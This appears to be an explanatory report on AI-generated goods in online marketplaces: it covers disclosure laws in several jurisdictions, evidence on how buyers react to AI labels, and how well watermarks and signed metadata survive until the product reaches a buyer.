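A shopper looking at a fox print on Etsy sees nothing new as a result. She could download the preview and try it in one company's checker after another, but this could work only if Etsy's processing has left the data in place.

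California's 2025 amendment, which AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) reproduces, requires large online platforms to detect standard origin data in the content they distribute from 1 January 2027. When the data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, platforms must clearly tell users, name the AI system, and let people inspect the data. They may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

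Whether this helps buyers depends on the definition of a "large online platform", which is a social media platform, file-sharing platform, mass messaging platform or stand-alone search engine with more than two million unique monthly users. Online marketplaces aren't on the list. Etsy and Amazon have search boxes, but these search their own stores and so aren't stand-alone. "File-sharing platform" more naturally describes a service like Dropbox, so it probably doesn't cover Etsy or Adobe Stock, although someone could argue that it does because both deliver digital files such as images.

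An earlier draft of the bill, quoted in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, also covered content-sharing platforms, advertising networks and web browsers. "Content-sharing" platforms might have included shops that sell digital prints, and browsers could have shown the data on any website.

Under current California law, if the fox seller promotes her print on Instagram or Pinterest, that platform will have to show the data, but Etsy won't have to repeat it when a buyer follows the link there. A buyer is more likely to see the data in a shop inside a social network, such as TikTok's, because the network is a covered platform.

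Two other duties may become more important over time. From January 2027, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly supply systems that leave out the required disclosures, an area where the EU's rules are weak. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must, where technically feasible, have them embed a record of the device and the time in photographs by default. A potter could then offer evidence that a camera took her photograph.

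The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Only the state attorney general and city or county lawyers can sue for the penalty. The details of the platform duties could still change. Copyright owners feared that letting users download content with its data attached would encourage piracy, and in April 2026 the Assembly committee proposed amending AB 2713 so that users would download only the data.

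### New York's notice about people who don't exist

New York has gone furthest in the US toward disclosure that shoppers will notice, though its law covers only advertisements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the synthetic performer law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Anyone who produces an advertisement they know contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose this. A synthetic performer is a figure made with AI or other software that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognizable as any real performer.

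The pictures of Henry the retiring bootmaker, which the British advertising regulator understood to be AI-generated, would probably need this notice in New York even if the boots were excellent and handmade, because the duty doesn't depend on anyone being misled about the goods.

The law also covers only the person in the advertisement, not the product, so an AI-generated picture of a lamp needs no notice unless it includes an AI-generated person. Audio advertisements are exempt, and so are advertisements for films, games and similar works if the generated person appears in the same way in the work itself. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Whoever makes the advertisement is responsible, so a marketplace that merely carries a seller's picture isn't liable.

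Product listings may not all count as advertisements. But a listing that shows a jumper on an AI-generated model is meant to sell the jumper, so a cautious seller would add the notice.

### Washington against the states

On the day Hochul signed that law, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to stop states from regulating AI piecemeal. It directed the FTC to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC published the resulting *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 7 July. The statement still appears to be a proposal, and it targets laws like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, not labelling laws.

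The FTC argues that a company deceives customers if it secretly steers its model toward ideological goals, and that a state law can't require this. A labelling law requires a company to say something true, so it is hard to see how it would conflict with that position. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) concludes that state transparency laws can arguably coexist with the proposal. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the dispute. The FTC also criticizes the state's revised version.

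Supporters of federal action worry about cost. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states, and argues that companies can't build fifty versions of one model. But the free-market institute opposes the FTC's method because it would have the agency police speech. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, is closer to the FTC's premise and treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue.

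EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says the FTC has no authority to override state laws and hasn't shown that complying with them deceives anyone. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government making itself the judge of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) adds that the FTC's proposal doesn't identify any deceived consumers.

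The objection that state laws create a patchwork of different rules is weaker for marking requirements than for most AI rules. A company that embeds hidden data in its pictures to comply with California law will probably do so for all its customers, and this does not harm buyers in Texas.

The executive order also asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, and it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. A short factual notice should be easier to defend than a ban. California's election laws offer limited support for this. According to the Assembly committee, courts have blocked one law that made platforms remove deceptive AI content and another that banned distributing it. The committee doesn't report that courts have blocked a third, which only requires a disclosure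 on AI-altered campaign material.

### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that provide generative AI services must tell users in advance that the services use generative AI and must label the output, with a clear notice for realistic fakes. Fines can reach 30 million won, around $20,000, but the government promised not to impose any for at least a year.

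The Act regulates companies that offer AI products and services. A seller who makes a poster with someone else's image generator is a user of AI, so the Act does not require her to label it, and the marketplace that lists the poster has no labelling duty either. A buyer would see a label only if the generator put a visible one on the picture and the seller left it there.

South Korea's government tried to close part of this gap in December 2025, after a spate of advertisements in which AI-generated experts recommended food and medicines. It announced that people who post AI-generated advertisements would have to label them, that platforms would have to make sure they did, and that nobody could remove the labels. It wanted these rules in place in early 2026, but they depend on amendments to the law on information networks. Anyone selling to Koreans should check whether those amendments are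 in force, because the AI Basic Act alone doesn't impose these requirements.

India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic AI-generated images, audio and video that portray a person or event and could pass for the real thing. A service that lets people create such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed a permanent record of its origin. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether content is AI-generated, check their answers by technical means, and label AI-generated content. A 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the picture, but the final rules set no minimum size.

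India's procedure resembles China's, but its definition covers only people and events, which leaves out most goods, such as a generated lamp. The definition does cover a generated model wearing a scarf. However, the rules for social networks probably don't apply to a marketplace, since people go there mainly to trade. A marketplace that gives sellers its own tool for generating models would have to label the results. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which could cost a large company far more than New York's fines.

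### The laws side by side

The table includes the EU's AI Act for comparison. It gives the main duties that bear on goods for sale.

| Jurisdiction | Who must act | What they must show or embed | Are marketplaces covered? | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI providers; professionals who publish deep fakes or some public-interest text | Hidden marking; visible label | Not for other people's goods | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marking by older systems |
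| China, labelling rules | AI companies, platforms and uploaders | Visible label and metadata | Probably, for the content of listings | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
| China, livestream rules | Sellers who run streams | Continuous notice of AI-generated people | Yes, platforms that host streams must act against AI deception | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if serious or uncorrected | 1 February 2026 |
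| California, generators | Providers with over a million monthly users | Hidden data in images, video and audio; a free checker | No | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026 |
| California, platforms | Large social, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services | A notice of origin data and access to it | Apparently not | $5,000 per violation per day | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Makers of advertisements | Conspicuous notice of a synthetic performer | Only for advertisements they make | $1,000, then $5,000 | 9 June 2026 |
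| South Korea | Businesses that provide AI | Advance notice to users; label on output | Only if they provide AI themselves | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period | 22 January 2026 |
| India | Services that generate content; large social networks | Prominent label; embedded record of origin where feasible | Probably not, unless they offer a generator | Possible loss of legal immunity | 20 February 2026 |

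## How buyers respond to AI labels

Telling buyers that a product is AI-generated is worthwhile only if they would act on the information. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains what can go wrong when buyers care about something they can't see. His main example was used cars, whose sellers know about faults that buyers can't spot. The same reasoning applies to art prints.

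Suppose buyers value a human-made print at $40 and an AI-generated one at $10, but can't tell them apart. They will pay the average value of a print. If a share s of the listings is AI-generated, that average is 40(1 − s) + 10s, or 40 − 30s. A human artist who needs $30 to cover her time and materials will leave when 40 − 30s falls below 30, which happens once AI prints make up more than a third of the listings. With 60 human prints and 30 AI prints, the price is exactly $30, and one more AI print pushes it below that. If every human artist needs $30, they all leave, and the price of the remaining AI prints falls to $10. Some buyers would still pay $40 for work that an artist would sell for $30, but they can no longer find it.

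Real artists have different costs, so they would leave in stages. An artist who needs $35 would leave when AI reaches a sixth of the listings. Her departure raises AI's share, which lowers the price the remaining artists get.

The example assumes that all buyers value prints the same way, know roughly how many listings are AI-generated, and learn nothing from a shop's reviews or reputation. It also assumes that prices can move and that an AI print costs less than $10 to supply. Its most important assumption is that buyers value a human-made print at $40 and an AI print at $10. If they valued both equally, hiding the prints' origin would drive nobody out of the market.

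Human artists can leave a market that AI enters even when buyers know which goods are AI-generated. On the stock image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, AI pictures were labelled and every picture cost the same, so Akerlof's mechanism could hardly operate. Many artists working without AI left anyway. Goldberg and Lam suggest that labelling helped human and AI pictures coexist, but the site labelled AI pictures throughout, so they had no unlabelled market to compare it with. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026), Kim, Jin and Lee found that illustrators on the art-sharing site Pixiv lost bookmarks after AI arrived. Those who drew franchises popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. Competition for attention could explain this even if nobody was misled.

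### The same work under two labels

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person than for an AI equivalent, but they did not have to spend any money when they answered.

Experiments that change only the label are more informative. Dibia cites one in which 565 people rated identical paintings labeled as either AI-generated or human-made. People liked the paintings less under the AI label and found them less beautiful, novel and meaningful. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, review similar results for music, news headlines and abstract paintings at an art fair. In one experiment they cite, people judged AI work less favorably even though they said they couldn't distinguish it from human work.

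The penalty for AI labels doesn't always appear. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read one of two stories of about 200 words, with a line saying a human wrote it, a line saying AI wrote it, or no author line. The label made no reliable difference to how creative, original or enjoyable readers found the story, or to whether they would recommend it. With only about 85 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small penalty, and readers may care more about who wrote a novel. Readers enjoyed the story more if they thought its author had worked hard on it, even when they thought the author was AI.

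Schilke and Reimann (2025) measured trust in people who admit to using AI, which is closer to a shop's reputation. They ran 13 preregistered experiments, committing to their methods in advance. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the more than 5,000 participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. According to DatBot's *AI transparency with customers*, a vendor's blog post, investors' trust in an advertiser fell by 18% when they learned that AI had helped create the advertisement, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

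The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. It was also the same whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an Etsy seller can't expect buyers to trust her more because the rules required her to disclose. Trust in the seller is only part of a decision to buy, though, and it may matter less to someone buying a print they can see than to someone paying for a designer's judgment.

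### What people do with their money

Buyers who rate a product lower won't necessarily pay less for it. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 people to rate answers from four unnamed AI models and bid for access to the models. Each participant named the most she would pay, the experimenter drew a price at random, and she bought at that price if her bid was high enough, so bidding more than the access was worth to her could cost her money. Participants clearly preferred some answers to others, but Karim found no significant link between how good they thought an answer looked and what they bid. The study doesn't test the effect of a label, since every answer came from AI, but it is a reason to look for evidence from actual purchases.

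Some of the best evidence comes from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where people pledge money to projects, often in exchange for the finished product. Kickstarter has required creators to disclose AI use since August 2023. It shows the disclosure on the project page with the creator's explanation. Separate statements cover AI content on the page and in the project itself, so backers can tell, for example, whether AI was used to make a mug or the picture of it.

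Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects from before and after the rule. They classed a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT." After August 2023, the money raised by AI-related projects fell by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, relative to all other projects. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, which makes the comparison more credible.

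Even so, the label alone may not have caused a fall that large. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by keywords in the projects' own text, so backers could have read about the AI there before the rule existed. About 15% of the whole sample counted as AI-related, but only 6% of projects after the rule carried a disclosure, which suggests that many projects in the "AI" group had no label. Backers may also have been souring on AI in general, or the new AI projects may have been weaker.

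Bai, Yao and Xu (2026), in *The Transparency Penalty Unraveled*, used a different method, weighting 41,073 Kickstarter projects so that those with and without an AI disclosure resembled each other. They also found that projects disclosing AI use received significantly less funding. The penalty was weaker for AI-generated pictures than for AI-generated text, particularly when AI made the final product. If book buyers react the same way, a label would cost a romance novelist more than a poster seller.

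The wording of a disclosure also matters. Among projects that disclosed, Wang and Liang's estimates imply that those with more specific explanations raised about twice as much as those with vague ones. Projects in which AI made most of the output raised less than half as much as those in which it played a supporting part, and a gushing tone was associated with raising about 40% less. Creators who write careful disclosures may run better projects, but in Wang and Liang's online experiments, participants were also more willing to pledge after reading a specific disclosure, largely because it made the creator seem more competent. An Etsy seller who writes "I drew the fox and used AI to fill in the snow" may lose fewer customers than one who writes "made with AI."

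Steam, the main online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024, and many people buy games with these disclosures. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that about one in five games released in 2025 disclosed generative AI, and it cites an estimate that games with disclosures grossed $660 million combined. That total doesn't measure how much the same games would have earned without the notice. Developers complain that the notice alone attracts bad reviews, according to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026). Developers also get no credit for disclosing only some of their AI use, such as audio, when players can see flaws typical of AI in the artwork.

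Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, looked for that effect in negative reviews. Words they associate with AI criticism occurred at a rate of 22.26% for games with a disclosure and 17.20% for those without. The gap of about five points could be chance, since its confidence interval runs from about −3 to +13. Only 19 games without a disclosure had enough negative reviews to include, and the word list contains terms such as "lazy" that players have long used about bad games. These reviews therefore don't establish the developers' complaint, though it may be right.

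### What buyers assume when nobody tells them

Most people shopping for a print or an e-book see no label, so they guess whether AI made it. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked readers to sort 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, into human and AI work and to name their favourite. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. The median score was 60%, slightly better than chance.

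People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. This was equally true of AI-generated favourites. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite. Between a third and two fifths of people, depending on their opinion of AI art, chose an AI-generated favourite and believed it was human work.

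It isn't clear whether people thought their favourite was human-made because they liked it, or liked it because they thought it was human-made. They named a favourite only after judging all 50 pictures, so they may have picked from those they had already decided were human. Chen and colleagues therefore turned to an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person had written it, and the AI poems got higher ratings overall. Nobody in either study paid for anything, but the finding is a problem for marketplaces that leave buyers to work out a print's origin, because buyers are least likely to suspect that the print they want most is AI-generated.

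Buyers also mistake human work for AI work. Dibia's September 2026 study of Amazon bestsellers found that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of 863 low-star reviews, but Dibia warns that suspicion is not proof. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, seven included no evidence. The 35.1% rate of suspicion for books about generative AI comes from 13 reviews of only three titles. Dibia gives more weight to cases in which several reviewers independently point to something concrete, such as AI-generated pictures in the book.

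A book's subject also affects how readers explain its faults. Among reviewers who strongly complained that a book was shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, but only 4.4% did so if it was about history, gardening or self-help. Human authors who write about AI therefore run a greater risk of being wrongly accused of using it. The accusations didn't seem to hurt sales much. Accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, against 7.0 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so the data couldn't include any books that suspicion had kept off the lists.

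Publishers can lose business when readers mistake real photographs for AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI image. Readers who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if the photograph was real. People who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to suspect its pictures, which would explain some of that gap. Labels on the AI images reduced the penalty slightly but did little to correct mistaken beliefs.

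### When only some sellers label

No marketplace will get every seller to disclose, so only some AI goods will carry labels. Buyers may then assume that anything unlabeled is human work. Psychologists found the same problem with fact-checks: warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested how AI labels affect belief in images on 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI images, and judged whether the events had happened. For two thirds of the participants, three of the six AI images carried a label. The label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.27 standard deviations, a modest effect. Seeing labels also raised belief in unlabeled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. Most of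 that increase seemed to be for the real photographs, where it was justified, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Results from larger experiments differ on how much this matters. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled images seem more authentic. In *It Works When It Works*, the overall effect was close to zero because labels also made people more suspicious of everything. All these experiments used news or political images, and nobody appears to have tested prints or patterns. Shoppers may check less carefully than participants asked to judge whether a picture is real.

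General suspicion can hurt honest sellers too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI made people trust the host less only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Etsy and Amazon also mix human and AI content.

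Suppose a site has 100 human prints and 100 AI prints, and buyers know these numbers. If only some of the AI prints are labelled, each labelled one sells for $10, while an unlabelled print sells for the average value of all the unlabelled prints.

| AI sellers who disclose | Price of an unlabelled print | What an AI seller gives up by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | $25.00 | $15.00 |
| 25 of 100 | $27.14 | $17.14 |
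| 50 of 100 | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| 75 of 100 | $34.00 | $24.00 |

Buyers in this example are right to trust unlabelled prints more as disclosure spreads, because fewer of those prints are AI-generated. They are wrong only if they treat a missing label as a guarantee. Partial labelling can also help human artists. An artist who needs $30 a print can stay in business if half the AI sellers disclose. However, each AI seller who discloses raises the price that the others can get for unlabelled prints, so the incentive to hide AI use grows as more sellers comply.

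The risk of exposure could offset that temptation. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when someone else revealed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. If half the sellers disclose, hiding AI use brings in $30 and disclosing it brings in $10. If exposed sellers earn nothing, hiding is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. The chance of exposure for a digital print is surely far lower. This may be why Chakrabarty and colleagues found no disclosure in any of the novels where they detected substantial AI text, although Amazon doesn't require a public notice.

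In theory, human sellers could solve the problem themselves. If they could prove that they made their prints, they would say so to earn the $40, and buyers would then treat silence as an admission. Economists call this unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that in practice it tends to be incomplete. Food companies with healthy products usually volunteer nutrition labels and the others often don't, whereas mandatory labels change what people buy. A laboratory can also check a nutrition label by measuring the sugar in a cereal, but anyone can type "hand-painted" into a listing, so buyers can't learn much from the sellers who leave it out.

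### Judging the product instead

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, has said that AI disclosures on a games store "make no sense" because nearly all future games will involve AI. He thinks they are as arbitrary as disclosing which programming language a developer used. On this view, buyers should ask whether the game is fun or the print is beautiful, and a label only distracts them. It may even make them worse off if they enjoy the same picture less because of it.

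Todasco and Cesare's readers liked a story about equally well under either label, and people who disliked AI art still often chose an AI picture as their favourite. Customers of the stock site bought many labelled AI pictures. Shoppers also seem untroubled by AI that helps to sell a product. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments with millions of users of an online retailer. Adding generative AI to the store's sales processes raised sales by up to 16.3%, though some uses had no detectable effect. The experiments didn't test AI-generated goods or labels.

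The main evidence against AI labels comes from experiments in which people rated identical paintings lower when told that AI had made them. Sweeney and other opponents of labels can call the lower ratings prejudice, since the paintings are the same. But people routinely pay for things they can't see in an object, such as an original painting instead of a perfect copy, or eggs from hens that live outdoors. A buyer who wants a print that a person drew doesn't want an AI print, even if she admires it before she finds out. Funding losses on Kickstarter suggest that some people hold this preference firmly enough to act on it, although AI may also make backers doubt that the creator can deliver. The number of shoppers who share the preference also affects whether a seller's silence counts as deceptive under fraud law.

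Sweeney's argument also works better for a poster than for a gardening guide or a crochet pattern, whose quality buyers can't judge before paying. They need clues about quality, and AI use is an imperfect one. Reimers and Waldfogel found that Amazon books containing AI text attract fewer readers, mostly because of which authors choose to use AI. A label would steer readers away from many weak books, but also from good books whose authors used AI.

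## Whether watermarks and signed metadata help buyers

In the example of the 200 prints, hiding AI use is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. EU law now requires AI companies to add markings that could raise that chance. But a marking helps a buyer only if it is still there when the product reaches her and she or the marketplace can read it.

Of the two main kinds of marking, watermarks tend to survive ordinary handling but hold little information, while signed metadata holds a detailed record but is easy to lose.

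### A pattern in the words

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually has several reasonable candidates for the next one. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermark that uses this freedom. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the model's vocabulary into two groups, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one of them. The favoured group contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ (gamma). The groups change with every token, so the software doesn't keep favouring the same words and the text reads normally.

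Anyone with the key can reconstruct the groups and count how many tokens came from the favoured one. The test compares that count, g, with what chance would produce in a text of T tokens:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is in the favoured group at each token, and 130 of the tokens came from that group. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, so z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. If each token were an independent coin toss, about one in 75,000 unmarked passages would reach 130.

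Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 33 of 50 tokens came from the favoured group, the proportion would be almost the same, but z would be only 2.3, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score at least as high. This is probably why the EU's Code of Practice asks for watermarks only in plain text of at least 200 tokens. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, a favoured share of 51.5% gives a z of about 9.5. A watermark could therefore still be detectable after an author rewrites most of a generated draft, if the person checking has the key and the whole book.

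Text watermarking also needs the model to have a real choice of words. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that text watermarks skip passages where the model has none. A crochet pattern repeats a small stock of abbreviations and numbers, so it probably carries a weaker watermark than a love scene of the same length, which offers a choice in nearly every sentence.

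Buyers don't yet appear to have a public way to check text for these watermarks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company extended its marking to text in the EU on 5 October. But its public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and looks only for OpenAI's signals. According to a blog post by the vendor Switas, the free checker Anthropic opened in September reads a file's metadata but not watermarks in text.

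### A pattern in the pixels

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-documented image watermark in wide use. By late 2025 Google had applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames. It consists of two neural networks that Google trained together. The embedder very slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and the detector scores how likely an image is to contain the watermark.

Let f be the embedder, which adds the watermark to a picture x, and let τ be a random edit such as cropping or compression. The detector g is trained to find the watermark in τ(f(x)) but not in τ(x). Training also limits how different the marked picture may look from the original, d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. A looser limit makes the watermark more likely to survive edits but easier to see.

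The engineers then choose the score at which the detector reports a watermark. Gowal and colleagues set it so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, on average, under the harshest edits they tested. They tested SynthID-O, a version available to Google's partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 common types of edit. It found 99.98% of the watermarked pictures, and 99.72% with every edit at its most severe setting. Seven rival systems found between 66% and 91% in the easier test.

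Google produced these figures for its own product. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that no image watermark in commercial use exposes its detection scores to the public, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The photographs also differ from much of what sells as wall art. Gowal and colleagues say that logos with a few flat colours, pixel art and sparse drawings are among the hardest pictures to watermark invisibly, and that a provider may decide to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. A fox drawn in a single black line, for example, has far less texture in which to hide a watermark than a watercolor fox.

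The test was also limited to ordinary handling and didn't cover deliberate removal. Young, Vaughan and colleagues conclude in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that skilled people can remove even the most robust hidden watermarks. Most print sellers lack that skill, but they don't need it to use removal tools.

### What a signature proves

Signed metadata is openly readable. *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), from C2PA, the standards body that maintains the format, describes how a generator attaches it. The software records that the file is new, that AI generated it, which tool did so and when. It then signs the record cryptographically and embeds it in the file.

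The signature ties the record to that picture. If somebody repaints the fox's tail without updating the record, the picture no longer matches it. Editing the record, for example to delete the words about AI, makes the signature fail. The C2PA checker distinguishes three results. "Trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on C2PA's list of approved signers. "Valid" means that the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list. "No Content Credentials found" means that the file either never had a record or lost it.

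Anyone can still delete the whole signed record, which leaves an ordinary picture file. The signature also doesn't prove that the record is true. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how much a person trusts the signer. OpenAI is in a position to know whether ChatGPT made a picture, so its signed record that ChatGPT did is convincing, but a record in which an unknown seller vouches for her own painting is about as reliable as her listing description.

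A signed metadata record can hold far more than a watermark, including crops, translations, and major and minor AI edits. It could show, for example, that an illustrator painted a fox and used AI only to extend the snow. Some systems combine the two by hiding a reference number in the watermark that leads to a stored copy of the record, so software could look the record up again if a shop strips it. SynthID-O's watermark holds 136 bits, which is too short for an editing history but long enough for a reference number.

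C2PA began certifying products in June 2025. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

### One poster from generator to buyer

Suppose a seller makes a watercolor fox in ChatGPT, which has added both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark to its images since May 2026. She crops the image in another program, lists posters of it on a marketplace and has a printing firm ship them.

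| Step | Signed metadata | Watermark | Who could read a marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT exports the picture | Present | Present | The seller and anyone she sends the file to |
| She crops and recolours it | Survives if her program supports C2PA | Very likely survives | The same people |
| She uploads it | Present if the edit preserved it | Very likely present | The marketplace |
| The marketplace makes a smaller listing picture | Probably lost | Probably survives | A shopper who saves the picture and tries the right checker |
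| The printer puts it on paper | Lost | Uncertain | Someone who photographs the poster, if the detector can cope |
| The buyer hangs it up | Lost | Uncertain | In practice, almost nobody |

No one except the seller will have a better copy than the one the marketplace receives. After that, the signed record rarely lasts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it. Platforms routinely re-encode pictures to save storage and load pages faster, so a record can disappear without anyone trying to hide it.

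The watermark is more likely than signed metadata to survive shrinking and compression, which are among the changes its designers train it to withstand. But a shopper still has to use the right company's checker, and if OpenAI's finds nothing, the result is inconclusive.

The least certain step is whether a watermark survives printing. Google's published test covers 30 edits, in groups such as colour, noise, overlaid text and geometry, but not printing. Researchers have tried printing with other systems. *TIACam* (2026) describes printing pictures, photographing the prints in different light and from different angles, and then recovering the hidden message. It compares four research methods, none of them Google's SynthID. A buyer might one day be able to point her phone at the fox poster above her sofa and learn where it came from, but nobody has shown that this works with the posters people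 buy now.

Digital downloads avoid some of these losses. If the marketplace passes on the seller's original file, the buyer may receive the signed metadata and the watermark intact. This includes a crochet pattern PDF that a chatbot exported directly, which the buyer could upload to a checker that reads PDFs. But she gets the file only after paying, when the best she can hope for is a refund.

### How often platforms keep and show markings

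The best evidence on what happens after an upload comes from social media, where auditors upload pictures they know are AI-generated and check whether the platform labels them.

Indicator, an online publication, did this in 2025 with posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and again in March 2026 with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that September with 17 files from ten popular tools. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable markings. The team also looked for deep fakes among public posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war."

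| Audit | Sample | Labelled by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Five platforms, October 2025 | 516 posts | 169 posts (33%) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest, March 2026 | Share of more than 200 files | 67% on each |
| YouTube, March 2026 | Share of the same files | About 50% |
| TikTok, March 2026 | Share of the same files | About a third |
| Instagram, March 2026 | 105 images | 15 images (14%) |
| Four platforms, September 2026 | 59 uploads | 36 uploads (61%) |
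| Deep fakes already on the four platforms, August 2026 | 43 posts | 14 posts (33%) |

None of these audits covers Etsy, Amazon or a stock image site. Of the platforms they cover, Pinterest is the most like a marketplace, because people use it to find things to buy, but most of them pay elsewhere.

The rates seem to be rising, though the audits used different files and platforms. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 uploads in March and 14 of 17 in September. Part of that increase may come from the choice of tools, and 17 files are too few to be sure. In September, TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, while Instagram and X labelled both. The platforms labelled all seven uploads of files from Google's Gemini. They labelled 16 of 27 uploads of still images, the closest match to a poster.

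The gaps exist partly because companies write their markings in different ways. IPTC, which maintains a metadata standard for news photographs, found that Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had recorded the AI use in a standard metadata field that the other three apparently weren't checking. Indicator also found that the result depended on the uploader's device. A marketplace trying to read markings would run into the same problems.

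Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their uploads to see which markings remained. The platforms had stripped most of the original ones, but OpenAI's and Google's checkers could still read their own companies' markings. This fits the idea that watermarks outlast metadata, at least on social media. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI labels into the files, where the next site to receive them could find the labels.

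The low figure for deep fakes is harder to interpret. The researchers counted a post only when it showed clear visible signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They also couldn't tell how many of the 29 unlabelled posts had ever carried a marking. Some may have been made with tools that don't add one, and others may have lost it during editing.

### What a missing mark is worth

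These losses affect what a buyer can conclude from a check. In a hypothetical marketplace with 1,000 listings, 400 are AI-generated. Generators marked 60% of those, or 240, and 30% of the marks survive to the listing, which leaves 72. If a buyer finds no mark on a listing, it is one of 928 unmarked listings, of which 600 are human works and 328 are AI works. The chance that it is AI-generated is therefore 328/928, or about 35%.

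Before she checked, it was 40%. The check has told her almost nothing.

If the buyer had found a watermark, it would have been strong evidence that the listing was AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human work, as in Google's test, it would flag on average fewer than one of the 600 human listings along with the 72 AI ones, so more than 99% of flagged listings would be AI-generated.

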